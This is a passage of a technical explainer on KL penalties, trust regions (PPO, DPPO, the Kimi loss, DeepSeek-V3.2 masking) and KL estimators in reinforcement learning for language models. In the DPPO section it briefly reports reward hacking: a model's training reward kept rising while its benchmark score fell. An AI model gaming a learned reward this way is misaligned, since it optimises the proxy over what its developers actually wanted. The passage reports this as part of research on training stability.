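| 4 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.91 | 0.07 | 2.54 |

The policy at round 4 is the optimum for β = 0.25. By round 10, C has a probability of 0.9998. No step exceeded 0.28 nats, yet the policy ended up 2.54 nats from its start, because the KLs of successive steps do not add up to the KL between the starting and final policies. A log of the KL per update can therefore show only small values while the policy drifts far from the reference model.

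Many training runs use both limits, and the same algebra covers them. Suppose each round subtracts β times the KL to π_ref and λ times the KL to the latest policy, and training starts from π_ref. Every exact round then gives a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(c · r), where c begins at zero and follows

c_next = (1 + λc) / (β + λ)

With β = 0, c grows by 1/λ every round without limit. With β above zero, c approaches 1/β for any λ, which gives the tilted distribution. If both coefficients are 1, c goes through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 toward 1, so the example converges to the policy in round 1 of the table. The penalty determines the final policy, while the trust region affects how quickly training approaches it. Recipes that periodically reset the reference model fall between the cases with and without a penalty.

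Exact rounds also preserve the first policy's probability ratios between equally rewarded responses over any number of rounds, but real rounds do not, because they rely on samples. If sampling error halves the probability of a correct answer in one round, a trust region measures the next step from the changed policy, and nothing pushes the probability back up. A penalty to a fixed reference does, and it pushes more strongly as the answer becomes rarer relative to the reference.

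Trust regions have an advantage when value estimates are noisy. In tasks with many steps, Q changes from round to round and the learner has to estimate it. The exact policy after k rounds depends on the sum of all past estimates, or equivalently on k times their average. Vieillard and colleagues established this in *Leverage the Average* (2020), and Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara restate it in *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) in a form that also covers an entropy term. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of 100 estimates has about a tenth of the error of a single estimate. With just a fixed reference, each new exact optimum would depend only on the latest estimate.

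Averaging does not reduce an error that repeats in every round. If a reward model consistently scores long answers too high, the policy's bias toward long answers grows with the number of rounds.

### The Kimi objective

The reinforcement learning loss of Moonshot AI's Kimi models looks unlike PPO's but belongs with mirror descent. The technical report on Kimi k1.5 (2025) takes the current model at the start of each iteration and calls it the reference model. Since the next iteration replaces it, it plays the role of the latest policy π_i. Taking logarithms in the formula for the exact solution, with strength τ, gives

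r(x, y) − τ · log Z(x) = τ · log( π*(y | x) / π_i(y | x) )

Kimi k1.5 trains the policy to satisfy this equation by minimizing the squared difference between its two sides. The normalizer Z is hard to compute, so the mean reward r̄ of the sampled group stands in for τ · log Z, and the loss for each response becomes

( r − r̄ − τ · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_i(y | x) ) )²

The later Kimi K2 model uses the same loss. Substituting the mean reward for τ · log Z is accurate when τ is large relative to the spread of rewards. In the three-response example, the mean reward is 0.35, while τ · log Z is 0.37 at τ = 10 and 0.56 at τ = 1.

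At the start of an iteration, the log-ratio is zero and the gradient is an ordinary policy gradient with advantage r − r̄, up to a constant factor. As the policy moves, the log-ratio offsets the advantage. With τ = 1, a response whose reward is 0.5 above the mean stops gaining probability once it is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as at the start of the iteration. The next iteration measures the log-ratio from the new policy. By the identity above, a hundred exact iterations would produce the same policy as one iteration at τ/100, so τ does not hold the model near its original weights.

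### Why ratios mislead in language models

For a robot controlled by a small network, the ratio of one sampled action is a rough but usable sign of how much the policy has changed. The ratio is less reliable for a language model, which chooses from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, most of them very unlikely. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, and PPO blocks any further increase. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, inside the usual band of 0.8 to 1.2, and PPO lets it fall further, even though this change moves 0.19 of the probability and the first moves only about 0.01.

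The total variation between two policies at one position is half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO's test estimates that average from a single sampled token, and the result depends mostly on how likely that token was.

Tokens that hit the clipping limit are often useful. Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that these tokens included many numbers and symbols, along with words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus". When they lifted the limit in both directions for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned markedly faster. Lifting only the lower limit gave the fastest start, but the model's entropy collapsed and its reward later fell.

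The mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer makes the ratio even less reliable. Qi and colleagues found that even with identical weights, the ratio varied widely for rare tokens, while the total variation stayed stable. Some of PPO's clipping is therefore a response to rounding error.

### DPPO's divergence mask

The remedy that Qi and colleagues propose, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), replaces the ratio test with an estimate of how much probability has moved. For each sampled token:

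1. Take μ, the probability that the inference engine gave the token when it generated it, and π, the trainer's current probability for the same token.
2. Reduce the vocabulary to two outcomes, this token and any other, and compute the divergence between the two distributions. For total variation, that is simply |π − μ|.
3. Check whether the update would push π further from μ. It would if the advantage is positive and π is already above μ, or if the advantage is negative and π is already below μ.
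4. If so, and if the divergence exceeds a threshold δ, set the token's gradient to zero. Otherwise keep the gradient, weighted by π/μ.

The two-outcome estimate never exceeds the true divergence and needs no extra memory. A fuller version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same. Most of the large runs with total variation used δ = 0.2, which would let through the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, but a threshold of 0.15 catches it. The KL version with δ = 0.05 also catches it, because the fall is 0.18 nats, while the rare token's rise is 0.01.

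To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close, but methods with no trust region collapsed as the mismatch between engine and trainer grew, even at a learning rate of about one millionth.

A trust region also failed when it was centered on the wrong distribution. Much open-source training code recomputes the old policy's probabilities in the trainer and measures the policy's change from those values. When Qi and colleagues made only this change to DPPO, the mismatch between the trainer's and the inference engine's probabilities grew and training collapsed. Measuring from the inference engine's probabilities avoids this, and they estimate that skipping the recomputation saves about a quarter of the training compute.

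They then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilize the method with no trust region. Blocking updates on responses with negative advantages where a token's probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more was enough, and this affected at most 0.5% of all updates. With a limit of 0.8, training still collapsed. They suggest a likely reason is that strongly punishing a token the model considers probable damages what it has already learned.

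In five larger experiments, which trained models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems, DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores than a GRPO variant with a raised upper clipping limit. The GRPO variant collapsed in one experiment, and CISPO, which caps the ratio but blocks no tokens, collapsed in another.

The theory gives weaker support than these experiments do. The TRPO bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), so it is undefined for language models, whose training does not discount future rewards (γ = 1). Qi and colleagues derive a replacement in which the penalty is 2ξT(T − 1) times the square of the largest total variation at any position, where T is the response length and ξ the largest reward. For 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, a total variation of 0.0007 makes this penalty about as large as the whole range of the reward, and DPPO's thresholds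 are more than 200 times higher than that. A second bound uses the average divergence and avoids the factor of T², but its penalty is always at least twice any gain in the estimate L, so it can only limit a loss, never guarantee an improvement.

One of their results also shows that a trust region does not always prevent reward hacking. On open-ended chat with a learned reward model, DPPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 59.4% to 80.9% by step 150, compared with 77.1% for GRPO. Between steps 150 and 450, the training reward rose from 51 to 70 but the benchmark score fell, which Qi and colleagues call reward hacking. DPPO's loss limits how far the policy moves in each step but has no penalty for moving away from a reference model, so nothing in it discouraged the policy from drifting far from that model in pursuit of higher reward.

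### Masking whole responses

DeepSeek (2025) uses a coarser mask to train DeepSeek-V3.2. For each response, it averages log(π_old/π_θ) over the tokens. It takes π_old directly from the inference engine, so the average reflects both policy lag and numerical mismatch. If the response has a negative advantage and the average exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek excludes the whole response from the policy gradient. According to DeepSeek, a model learns most from its own mistakes, and mistakes that the current policy is now unlikely to make can mislead it. The company reports that the mask stabilized some otherwise unstable runs.

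Averaging over a response can hide large changes in a few tokens. If the probability of one token in 200 falls from 0.9 to 0.05 and the rest don't change, the average is only 0.014 nats per token, though DPPO would flag that token. DeepSeek's loss also clips each token's ratio, which adds protection.

In DeepSeek-V3.2's loss, the mask multiplies only the clipped policy gradient term. The KL penalty to the reference model is a separate term, so masked responses still contribute to it. The loss therefore combines a trust-region limit with a penalty toward the reference model.

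Two other measures remove sources of mismatch. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, and small numerical differences can change which ones it selects. The trainer therefore reuses the inference engine's choices. DeepSeek also excludes very unlikely tokens during sampling and applies the same cutoff to the policy in training, so that both distributions cover the same tokens.

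### Refinements in 2026

PPO and DPPO both zero the gradient of a token that has moved too far, so nothing brings the token back. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replace DPPO's cutoff with a smooth weight. For an update that moves away from the sampling policy, the weight is 1 − |π − μ|/δ, where π and μ are the token's probabilities under the current and sampling policies. With δ = 0.2, a shift of 0.1 halves the gradient, and a shift of 0.3 gives a weight of −0.5, which pushes the token back. Ordinary KL or total variation penalties to the sampling policy sometimes did worse in their tests, because the gradients of those penalties depend on the ratio π/μ.

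DPPO's third step, the check on direction, still uses only the sampled token. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates whether the next gradient step will raise the divergence over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the engine gave three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, and the policy now gives them 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. The second token is already above its old value, so DPPO would treat a further increase as moving the policy away from the engine. But most of the added probability would come from the first token, which has risen well above its old value, so the increase would bring the two distributions closer together.

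*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies trust-region methods by the divergence they limit and how they estimate it. PPO limits total variation with a one-sample estimate. DAPO allows larger increases in the probability ratio than PPO does, and its range of roughly 0.8 to 1.26 corresponds to a one-sample KL limit of 0.23 on the log-ratio. The paper's best combination, KL weighted by the sampled token's probability, improved on standard GRPO by up to 50% on mathematics and 14% on coding.

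All three refinements improve how a single step is measured or controlled. The table compares these limits with the penalty. Several recent recipes for training reasoning models keep the step limits but drop the penalty.

| Limit | What it compares | Effect on the optimum | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty to a fixed reference | Policy and frozen reference model | Moves it to the tilted distribution | Drift away from the starting model over a whole run |
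| TRPO constraint, PPO clipping, mirror descent, Kimi loss | Policy and its version at the start of the round | None | Steps too long for the data behind them |
| DPPO mask, DeepSeek-V3.2 response mask | Policy and the inference engine's probabilities | None intended | Collapse from stale or mismatched samples |

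## Estimating the KL from sampled text

The exact KL is a sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from the responses the policy has just generated. The code applies a formula to each sampled token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model, then averages the results. The choice of formula affects how far the estimate is likely to be from the true KL.

### Three formulas

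Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared the three formulas that researchers now call k1, k2 and k3. They need only the probabilities of the sampled token, so the code doesn't have to store those of every other token in the vocabulary. With r = π_ref/π_θ for the sampled token, they are:

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = (log r)² / 2
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of the KL, so its average over the policy's tokens is exactly the KL. In statistical terms, it is unbiased. A single value is negative whenever the reference model gives the token a higher probability than the policy does. When the two models are close, the average is a small difference between much larger positive and negative amounts, and a small sample estimates it poorly.

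k2 squares the log-ratio, so no value is negative. Its average is not the KL, but the two nearly agree when the policy is close to the reference model.

k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The added term averages to zero under the policy:

Σ π_θ · (π_ref/π_θ − 1) = Σ π_ref − Σ π_θ = 1 − 1 = 0

k3 is therefore unbiased as well. It is never negative because the curve log r touches the straight line r − 1 at r = 1 and lies below it everywhere else, and k3 is the gap between the line and the curve. For r close to 1, the gap is about (r − 1)²/2, so it shrinks much faster than k1 does.

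### Two cases by hand

In the earlier two-token vocabulary, suppose the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then r is 0.556 for the first token and 5 for the second. The first token gives k1 = 0.588, k2 = 0.173 and k3 = 0.143. The second gives k1 = −1.609, k2 = 1.295 and k3 = 2.391. Weighting these values by 0.9 and 0.1 gives the means in the table, which also shows a policy much closer to the reference.

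| | Mean, policy (0.9, 0.1) | Standard deviation | Mean, policy (0.55, 0.45) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.368 | 0.659 | 0.00501 | 0.0998 |
| k2 | 0.285 | 0.337 | 0.00500 | 0.0005 |
| k3 | 0.368 | 0.674 | 0.00501 | 0.0007 |

For the distant policy, k2 is 23% too low and k3 varies slightly more than k1. For the close policy, k2's bias is negligible and k3's standard deviation is about 150 times smaller than k1's. Estimating the close policy's KL to within about 10% takes about 40,000 independent tokens with k1 and two with k3.

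Schulman found the same pattern with pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, k1's standard deviation was 20 times the KL and k3's was 1.42 times. At a true KL of 0.5, the ratios were 2 and 1.7, and k2's bias had grown from 0.2% to 25%. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2 because it was unbiased and had a slightly lower standard deviation. The two-token example shows that this ranking doesn't hold for every pair of distributions.

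Statisticians call an added term like r − 1 a control variate. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, describe it as generally reducing the variance, while Amini and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this. Any multiple λ of r − 1 would leave k1 unbiased, and they show that the best multiple is

λ = ( KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) ) / Var(r)

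k3 always uses λ = 1. The best value is 0.99 for the policy (0.55, 0.45), but only 0.49 for (0.9, 0.1), so k3 overcorrects there. Schulman chose 1 because the best value depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, and because 1 guarantees that the estimate is never negative. k3's advantage over k1 is therefore dependable only near the reference model.

### The heavy tail of k3

The overcorrection becomes severe when the policy has almost stopped using a token that the reference model still uses often. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the policy gives one of them a probability of 0.0001 while the reference model gives it 0.1. The true KL is 0.105 nats. The rare token has r = 1,000, so its k3 is 992, while its k1 is −6.9. The common token has a k3 of 0.005.

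About 90% of 1,000-token samples contain no rare token, and in those k3 averages 0.005, a twentieth of the true KL. In a sample with one rare token, k3 averages 1.0, nearly ten times the true KL. k3 is still unbiased because its rare, very large values offset the frequent underestimates. k1 averages 0.105 without a rare token and 0.098 with one. The standard deviation per token is 0.07 for k1 and 9.9 for k3.

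Amini and colleagues observed this problem when they fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews. They estimated its KL to the original model on 512 prompts, repeating each estimate many times. With one response per prompt, the k1 estimate was 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the k3 estimate was 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The extreme values often came from negative reviews, which the original model produced readily but the fine-tuned model almost never wrote. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low mean to numerical instability, but missing the rarest responses would also lower it, as in the example above. Estimating the best λ from 1,000 responses removed the instability, but the standard deviation was then 0.16, no better than k1's.

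This experiment calculated r from the probabilities of whole responses, whereas training code commonly calculates an estimate for each token and adds them up, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025). Both methods give the same k1, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, but they can give very different values of k3. If each of 500 tokens has r = 1.01, their k3 values add up to 0.025, but the ratio for the whole response is 1.01^500, or about 145, which gives a k3 of 139. The two methods have the same average over all responses. Adding up token estimates is far less likely to produce extreme values, though a single token with a very large r can still dominate the sum.

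### Using the whole next-token distribution

Code that keeps both models' probabilities for every possible next token, not just the sampled one, can compute the KL at each position exactly:

KL_t = Σ_v π_θ(v | s_t) · log( π_θ(v | s_t) / π_ref(v | s_t) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Adding up KL_t over the positions of a sampled response gives an unbiased, nonnegative estimate of the whole-response KL. Amini and colleagues call it the Rao-Blackwellized estimator, after the statistical technique of replacing a random quantity with its average given what is already known. Here, KL_t replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token.

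In their GPT-2 test, this estimator reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. That halves the variance, about the same reduction as using k1 with twice as many responses. Some variance remains because the estimate still depends on which text the policy sampled before each position.

Amini and colleagues also present a proof that the estimator's variance never exceeds k1's, but this isn't true for every pair of models. Suppose the policy starts with A or B equally often and then always writes x. The reference model starts with A 20% of the time and always follows it with x. It starts with B 80% of the time and follows it with x a quarter of the time. Ax and Bx each have a probability of 0.5 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference, so k1 is always 0.916, which is exactly the KL. The position-by-position estimate has higher variance because it is 0.223 for Ax and 1.609 for Bx. The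 reduction in variance is therefore an empirical finding that probably holds for most models.

The full-distribution method was also useful in training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each method's estimate of the KL gradient, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. The full-distribution method produced 76% of the models with the best combinations of high reward and low KL.

Summing over the whole vocabulary adds little computation compared with running the model, but storing the probabilities takes a lot of memory. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary of a modern language model at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. At four bytes per probability, a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens takes 520 kilobytes per position, or about half a gigabyte per model for a 1,000-token response.

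Their top-k KL needs much less memory. At each position, it works as follows:

1. Compute the exact KL terms for the k tokens that the sampling policy considers most likely, for example k = 32.
2. Draw one extra token from the rest of the vocabulary, called the tail.
3. Multiply that token's log-ratio by the tail's total probability and add the result to the exact part.

Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the reference model gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The true KL is 0.234. With k = 1, the exact part is 0.90 × log 1.5, or 0.365. The extra token adds −0.120 if it is the second token and −0.230 if it is the third, so the estimate is 0.245 or 0.135. Its mean is 0.234 and its standard deviation is 0.033, compared with 0.526 for k1.

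Zhang and Ba prove that at any position, the top-k estimate has no more variance than k1 computed from a token drawn from the same distribution. The guarantee doesn't extend to k3, which can be less noisy than top-k with a small k when the policy is very close to the reference. Zhang and Ba also considered estimating the tail from the response's own token, which avoids drawing another token from the tail, but the response's token is usually among the top k and then gives no information about the tail. If the tail holds 1% of the probability, a separate draw makes the mean square of the tail term 100 times smaller than using the response's token does.

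Leaving out the tail would give 0.365 in the example, more than 50% above the true value, but the error shrinks as k grows. Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, penalizing the forward KL to a moving-average reference model. With k = 32, average accuracy on seven test sets was 42.3% with the tail term and 42.2% without it. The same setup with the k3 estimator reached 34.8%, but with twice the learning rate, so the better estimator may not account for the whole difference.

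### Token-level and whole-response KL

The KL of a whole response equals the expected sum of the KLs at each position, with the preceding text sampled from the policy. Papers and training logs use "token-level KL" for several quantities derived from that sum, and their values can be very different. Take a batch of two responses, one with 100 tokens and one with 900, each with a total estimated KL of 5 nats:

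- The average per response is 5 nats.
- The average over all 1,000 tokens is 0.01 nats.
- Averaging within each response first gives 0.05 and 0.0056, and the mean of those is 0.028 nats.

All three describe the same policy, but multiplying them by the same β gives very different penalties. They also scale differently with response length. If responses become four times as long while the KL per token stays the same, the KL per response quadruples.

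Zhang and Ba use the distinction differently, to separate two training objectives. With whole-response KL, each token's gradient includes its effect on the divergence at all later tokens, while with their token-level KL it includes only the divergence at the token's own position. The two objectives have the same total value and differ only in their gradients.

### Reading the logged curve

All of these estimates assume that the sampled tokens came from the policy whose probabilities the code uses. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 on tokens from any other source stays nonnegative but doesn't estimate the KL in either direction. A lagging inference engine causes this problem. If the policy is at (0.9, 0.1) and the engine still samples at (0.8, 0.2), k1 averages 0.148 and k3 averages 0.593, while the true KL is 0.368. Weighting each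 token by π_θ divided by its sampling probability corrects both averages. The full-distribution KL needs no such weight at the current position, although the text before it still came from the older model.

A k1 curve can go negative by chance. With the policy at (0.55, 0.45), about 31% of 100-token samples have a negative average. If the average stays negative over many large batches, the tokens are coming from a distribution other than the policy's. In the extreme case where the engine still has the reference model's weights, the average of k1 is the negative of the forward KL. The sign of k3 can't reveal this mismatch, because k3 is never negative.

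Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that practitioners watch the KL curve during training and that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. The lecture's sample code sums k1 over each response. Lambert's example of a healthy curve comes from a GRPO run on the open model OLMo-2-7B. Over about a million episodes, the verifiable reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated. The run used β = 0, so the KL was only a diagnostic.

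The KL estimate can also be used to adjust β during training. Lambert describes how the first paper to apply RLHF to language models did this to reach a chosen target KL. After each batch, the controller calculated how far the measured KL was from the target as a fraction of the target, limited that fraction to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by one plus a tenth of the result. With a target of 6 nats, estimates of 9 and 900 both raise β by 2%. The limit keeps a single wild estimate from changing β much, but a persistent bias in the estimates would still steer the policy to the wrong KL.

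## Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Training code can subtract a KL estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, as PPO-based RLHF normally does with k1, or add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does with k3. The same formula produces different gradients in the two placements, and a formula that estimates the KL well can still push the policy in the wrong direction.

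### The two terms of the gradient

Let k(y) be an estimate of the KL from one sampled response y. Its average is the sum of π_θ(y) · k(y) over all responses. Changing the weights changes how often the policy produces each response. It also changes the value of k, because the formula contains π_θ. The product rule gives a term for each effect:

∇_θ E[k] = E[ k · ∇_θ log π_θ(y) ] + E[ ∇_θ k ]

The first term is a policy gradient with k in place of the reward, and putting k in the reward computes only this term. When k is in the loss, automatic differentiation returns only the second term, because it treats the sampled responses as fixed and omits the effect of the weights on which responses appear. Shah and colleagues point out that putting the same unbiased estimate in both places recovers the full gradient, provided the samples come from the current policy.

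How much the missing term matters depends on the formula. With r = π_ref/π_θ as before, the derivatives are:

- ∇k1 = ∇log π_θ
- ∇k2 = −log r · ∇log π_θ
- ∇k3 = (1 − r) · ∇log π_θ

The average of ∇log π_θ is zero, which is why a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. The second term therefore averages to zero for k1, so k1 gives the whole KL gradient on average when it is in the reward, but only noise when it is in the loss. The gradient of k2 in the loss is ∇log π_θ multiplied by −log r, which is k1, so it matches the gradient from k1 in the reward on every sample.

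### Six gradients by hand

Suppose a single weight z, a logit, controls the two-token policy, so that the first token has probability σ(z). At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, ∇log π_θ is 0.1 for the first token and −0.9 for the second. If a penalty multiplies these by c₁ and c₂, the average gradient is

0.9 · c₁ · 0.1 + 0.1 · c₂ · (−0.9) = 0.09 · (c₁ − c₂)

With a reference of (0.5, 0.5), the true gradient of the KL is 0.09 · log 9, or 0.198. The gradient is positive, so the KL grows with z and a correct penalty lowers z.

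| Estimate and placement | c₁ | c₂ | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.198 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.198 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.444 | −4 | 0.400 |
| k2 in the reward | 0.173 | 1.295 | −0.101 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.143 | 2.391 | −0.202 |

k3 in the loss gives exactly the gradient of the forward KL, which is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. It points the right way but is twice as large as the gradient of the reverse KL.

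k3 in the reward has the wrong sign. The policy produces the second token less often than the reference model does, so a penalty should encourage that token. k1 is −1.609 there, and subtracting a negative number from the reward gives a bonus. k3 is never negative, so it charges the second token 2.391 and the first token only 0.143. The update makes the second token rarer still, which raises its k3 further. k2 in the reward fails for the same reason.

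In general, k3 in the reward gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient, here 0.198 − 0.400 = −0.202. The two nearly cancel when the policy is close to the reference model. For the policy (0.55, 0.45), the true gradient is 0.0497 but k3 in the reward gives −0.0003, so the penalty has practically no effect. If the policy is (0.5, 0.5) and the reference is (0.9, 0.1), k3 in the reward pushes in the correct direction, at about a quarter of the correct strength. In that example the policy is less concentrated than its reference, but reinforcement learning tends to make it more concentrated, as in the table.

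### A bug or a design choice

Tang and Munos prove in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that, when used in the loss, k1 has zero expected gradient, k3 has the expected gradient of the forward KL, and k2 has the correct expected gradient even though it is a biased estimate of the KL. (Their use of "forward" and "reverse" is the opposite of the one here.) They call using k3 in the loss a bug. The pull of k3 toward the reference comes entirely from r − 1, the term Schulman added to reduce variance. If the code multiplies that term by λ, the pull scales with λ and is zero at λ = 0.

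Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the correct loss for each direction of the KL in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. They also show that the average of k3 is exactly the unnormalized KL, which extends the divergence to quantities that need not sum to one by adding the difference between their totals. This difference is zero for ordinary probabilities.

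*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that k1 in the reward is equivalent to k2 in the loss. The paper describes this equivalence as previously unrecognized, although Tang and Munos had derived the same gradient for k2 a few months earlier and noted that code could also get it by using the log-ratio as a fixed multiplier. Liu and colleagues also explain what is wrong with k3 in the loss. Its multiplier, 1 − r, is the first-order approximation of the correct one, −log r. If the policy makes a token 100 times as likely as the reference model does, the correct multiplier is 4.6, but k3's is 0.99 and can never exceed 1. If the policy makes the token 100 times less likely, the correct multiplier is −4.6, but k3's is −99.

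The difference changes which policy training converges to. Tang and Munos tested this on problems with 100 possible outcomes and random rewards. With a correct gradient, the policy came closer to the tilted distribution as the number of samples per step grew, but with k3 in the loss it converged to the forward-KL optimum.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 problems from MATH at β = 0.001 and plotted reward against KL. k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves, while k1 in the loss gave the highest KL for a given reward, regardless of β. They then used the KL for distillation, training the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that initially differed greatly from it. k3 in the loss barely reduced the reverse KL, while the correct gradient reduced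 it steadily.

### Gradients over many tokens

For the KL of a whole response, which includes each token's effect on later positions, the full gradient is:

∇_θ KL = E[ Σ_t ( Σ_{u ≥ t} k1_u ) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y_t | s_t) ]

The inner sum adds up the log-ratios from position t to the end of the response. Code that defines a separate KL loss for each token keeps only the u = t term. Tang and Munos call the result a partial gradient.

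The earlier example with A, B and x shows what the partial gradient misses. The policy starts with A or B equally often and then always writes x. The log-ratio is 0.916 for both Ax and Bx, so shifting probability between A and B has no first-order effect on the KL. But at the first position alone, the log-ratio is 0.916 for A and −0.470 for B. A per-token loss therefore pushes the policy toward B, even though the x that follows B adds 1.386 nats to the log-ratio.

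In the distillation experiment, the whole-response gradient reduced the KL faster than the best per-token loss. Subtracting the average log-ratio of the other responses in the batch made the gradient less noisy and helped further, as did leaving out the log-ratios of earlier tokens, which contribute nothing on average.

With k3 in the loss, the per-token gradient is the gradient of the forward KL at each position, averaged over text that the policy wrote. The whole-response forward KL would need an average over text from the reference model. k3 in the loss therefore follows the gradient of neither the forward nor the reverse KL for whole responses.

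### Four configurations in training

*A Comedy of Estimators* tested k1 and k3 both in the reward and in the loss. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH training set at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They sampled five responses per prompt, updated only on fresh samples, and used the average reward of the other four responses as each response's baseline. The last column of the table covers separate runs with stale samples.

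| Configuration | Fresh samples | Stale samples |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at several values of β | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Unstable |
| No penalty | Stable | Unstable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and a figure caption give conflicting results for 0.1. Where training was stable, accuracy was about the same as with no penalty, which is consistent with the penalty's expected gradient being zero. Liu and colleagues ran the same comparison at β = 0.5 with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the curves were nearly indistinguishable. The noise from k1 in the loss is therefore not always harmful. Its size is proportional to β and doesn't shrink as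 the policy approaches the reference model, so a large β is riskier.

Shah and colleagues tested the two stable configurations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy was higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss on all of them. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6.21% in mathematics and 19.06% in the sciences. For Llama it was 15.94% in mathematics and 3.65% in the sciences. A relative improvement of 19% would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 48%. Qwen improved more in the sciences and Llama more in mathematics, so the results don't show that a correct gradient is especially helpful outside the training domain.

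Another test supports the explanation that the gradient matters more than the formula. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing gradient term. This setup, k1 in the reward alone, and k1 in both places all beat k3 in the loss alone. The best results came from k1 in the reward alone for mathematics and from k3 in both places for the sciences.

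The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the comparisons hold β fixed, and the same β does not give every penalty the same strength. In the two-token example, k3 in the loss pulls the policy toward the reference model twice as strongly as k1 in the reward. Lower values of β gave higher accuracy in these runs, so k1 in the reward might have won partly by restraining the policy less. But Liu and colleagues found that, at the same β, k3 in the loss restrained the policy less than k2 in the loss, with a larger gap from the reference model's probabilities and more variable rewards. A comparison at equal KL would separate the effect of the penalty's strength from that of its form. Tang and Munos made one at low KL and found little difference. Shah and colleagues examined two possible explanations for the gap in accuracy: the forward KL, which was lower with k3 in the loss, and the policy's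 entropy, which was lower with k1 in the reward. They concluded that neither accounts for it.

Training with no penalty can work better than training with a correct one. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on fresh samples to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run with no penalty did better than the runs with β = 0.1.

The penalty was more useful when the samples were stale. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the Countdown number puzzle at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level lets the sampling policy lag further behind the policy being trained. At β = 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept training stable, but runs without a penalty became unstable. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss on every evaluation. Apparently, a penalty too weak to restrict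 the policy much can still offset some of the damage from stale samples.

### Why k3 in the loss trains stably

The forward KL is zero only when the policy equals the reference model, so k3 in the loss still pulls the policy toward the reference model, though with the wrong strength. The error is small when the policy is close to the reference model. For the policy (0.55, 0.45), k3 in the loss gives a gradient of 0.0500, and the true gradient is 0.0497. Fine-tuning changes the next-token probabilities only slightly at most positions in a response, so the two gradients are usually close.

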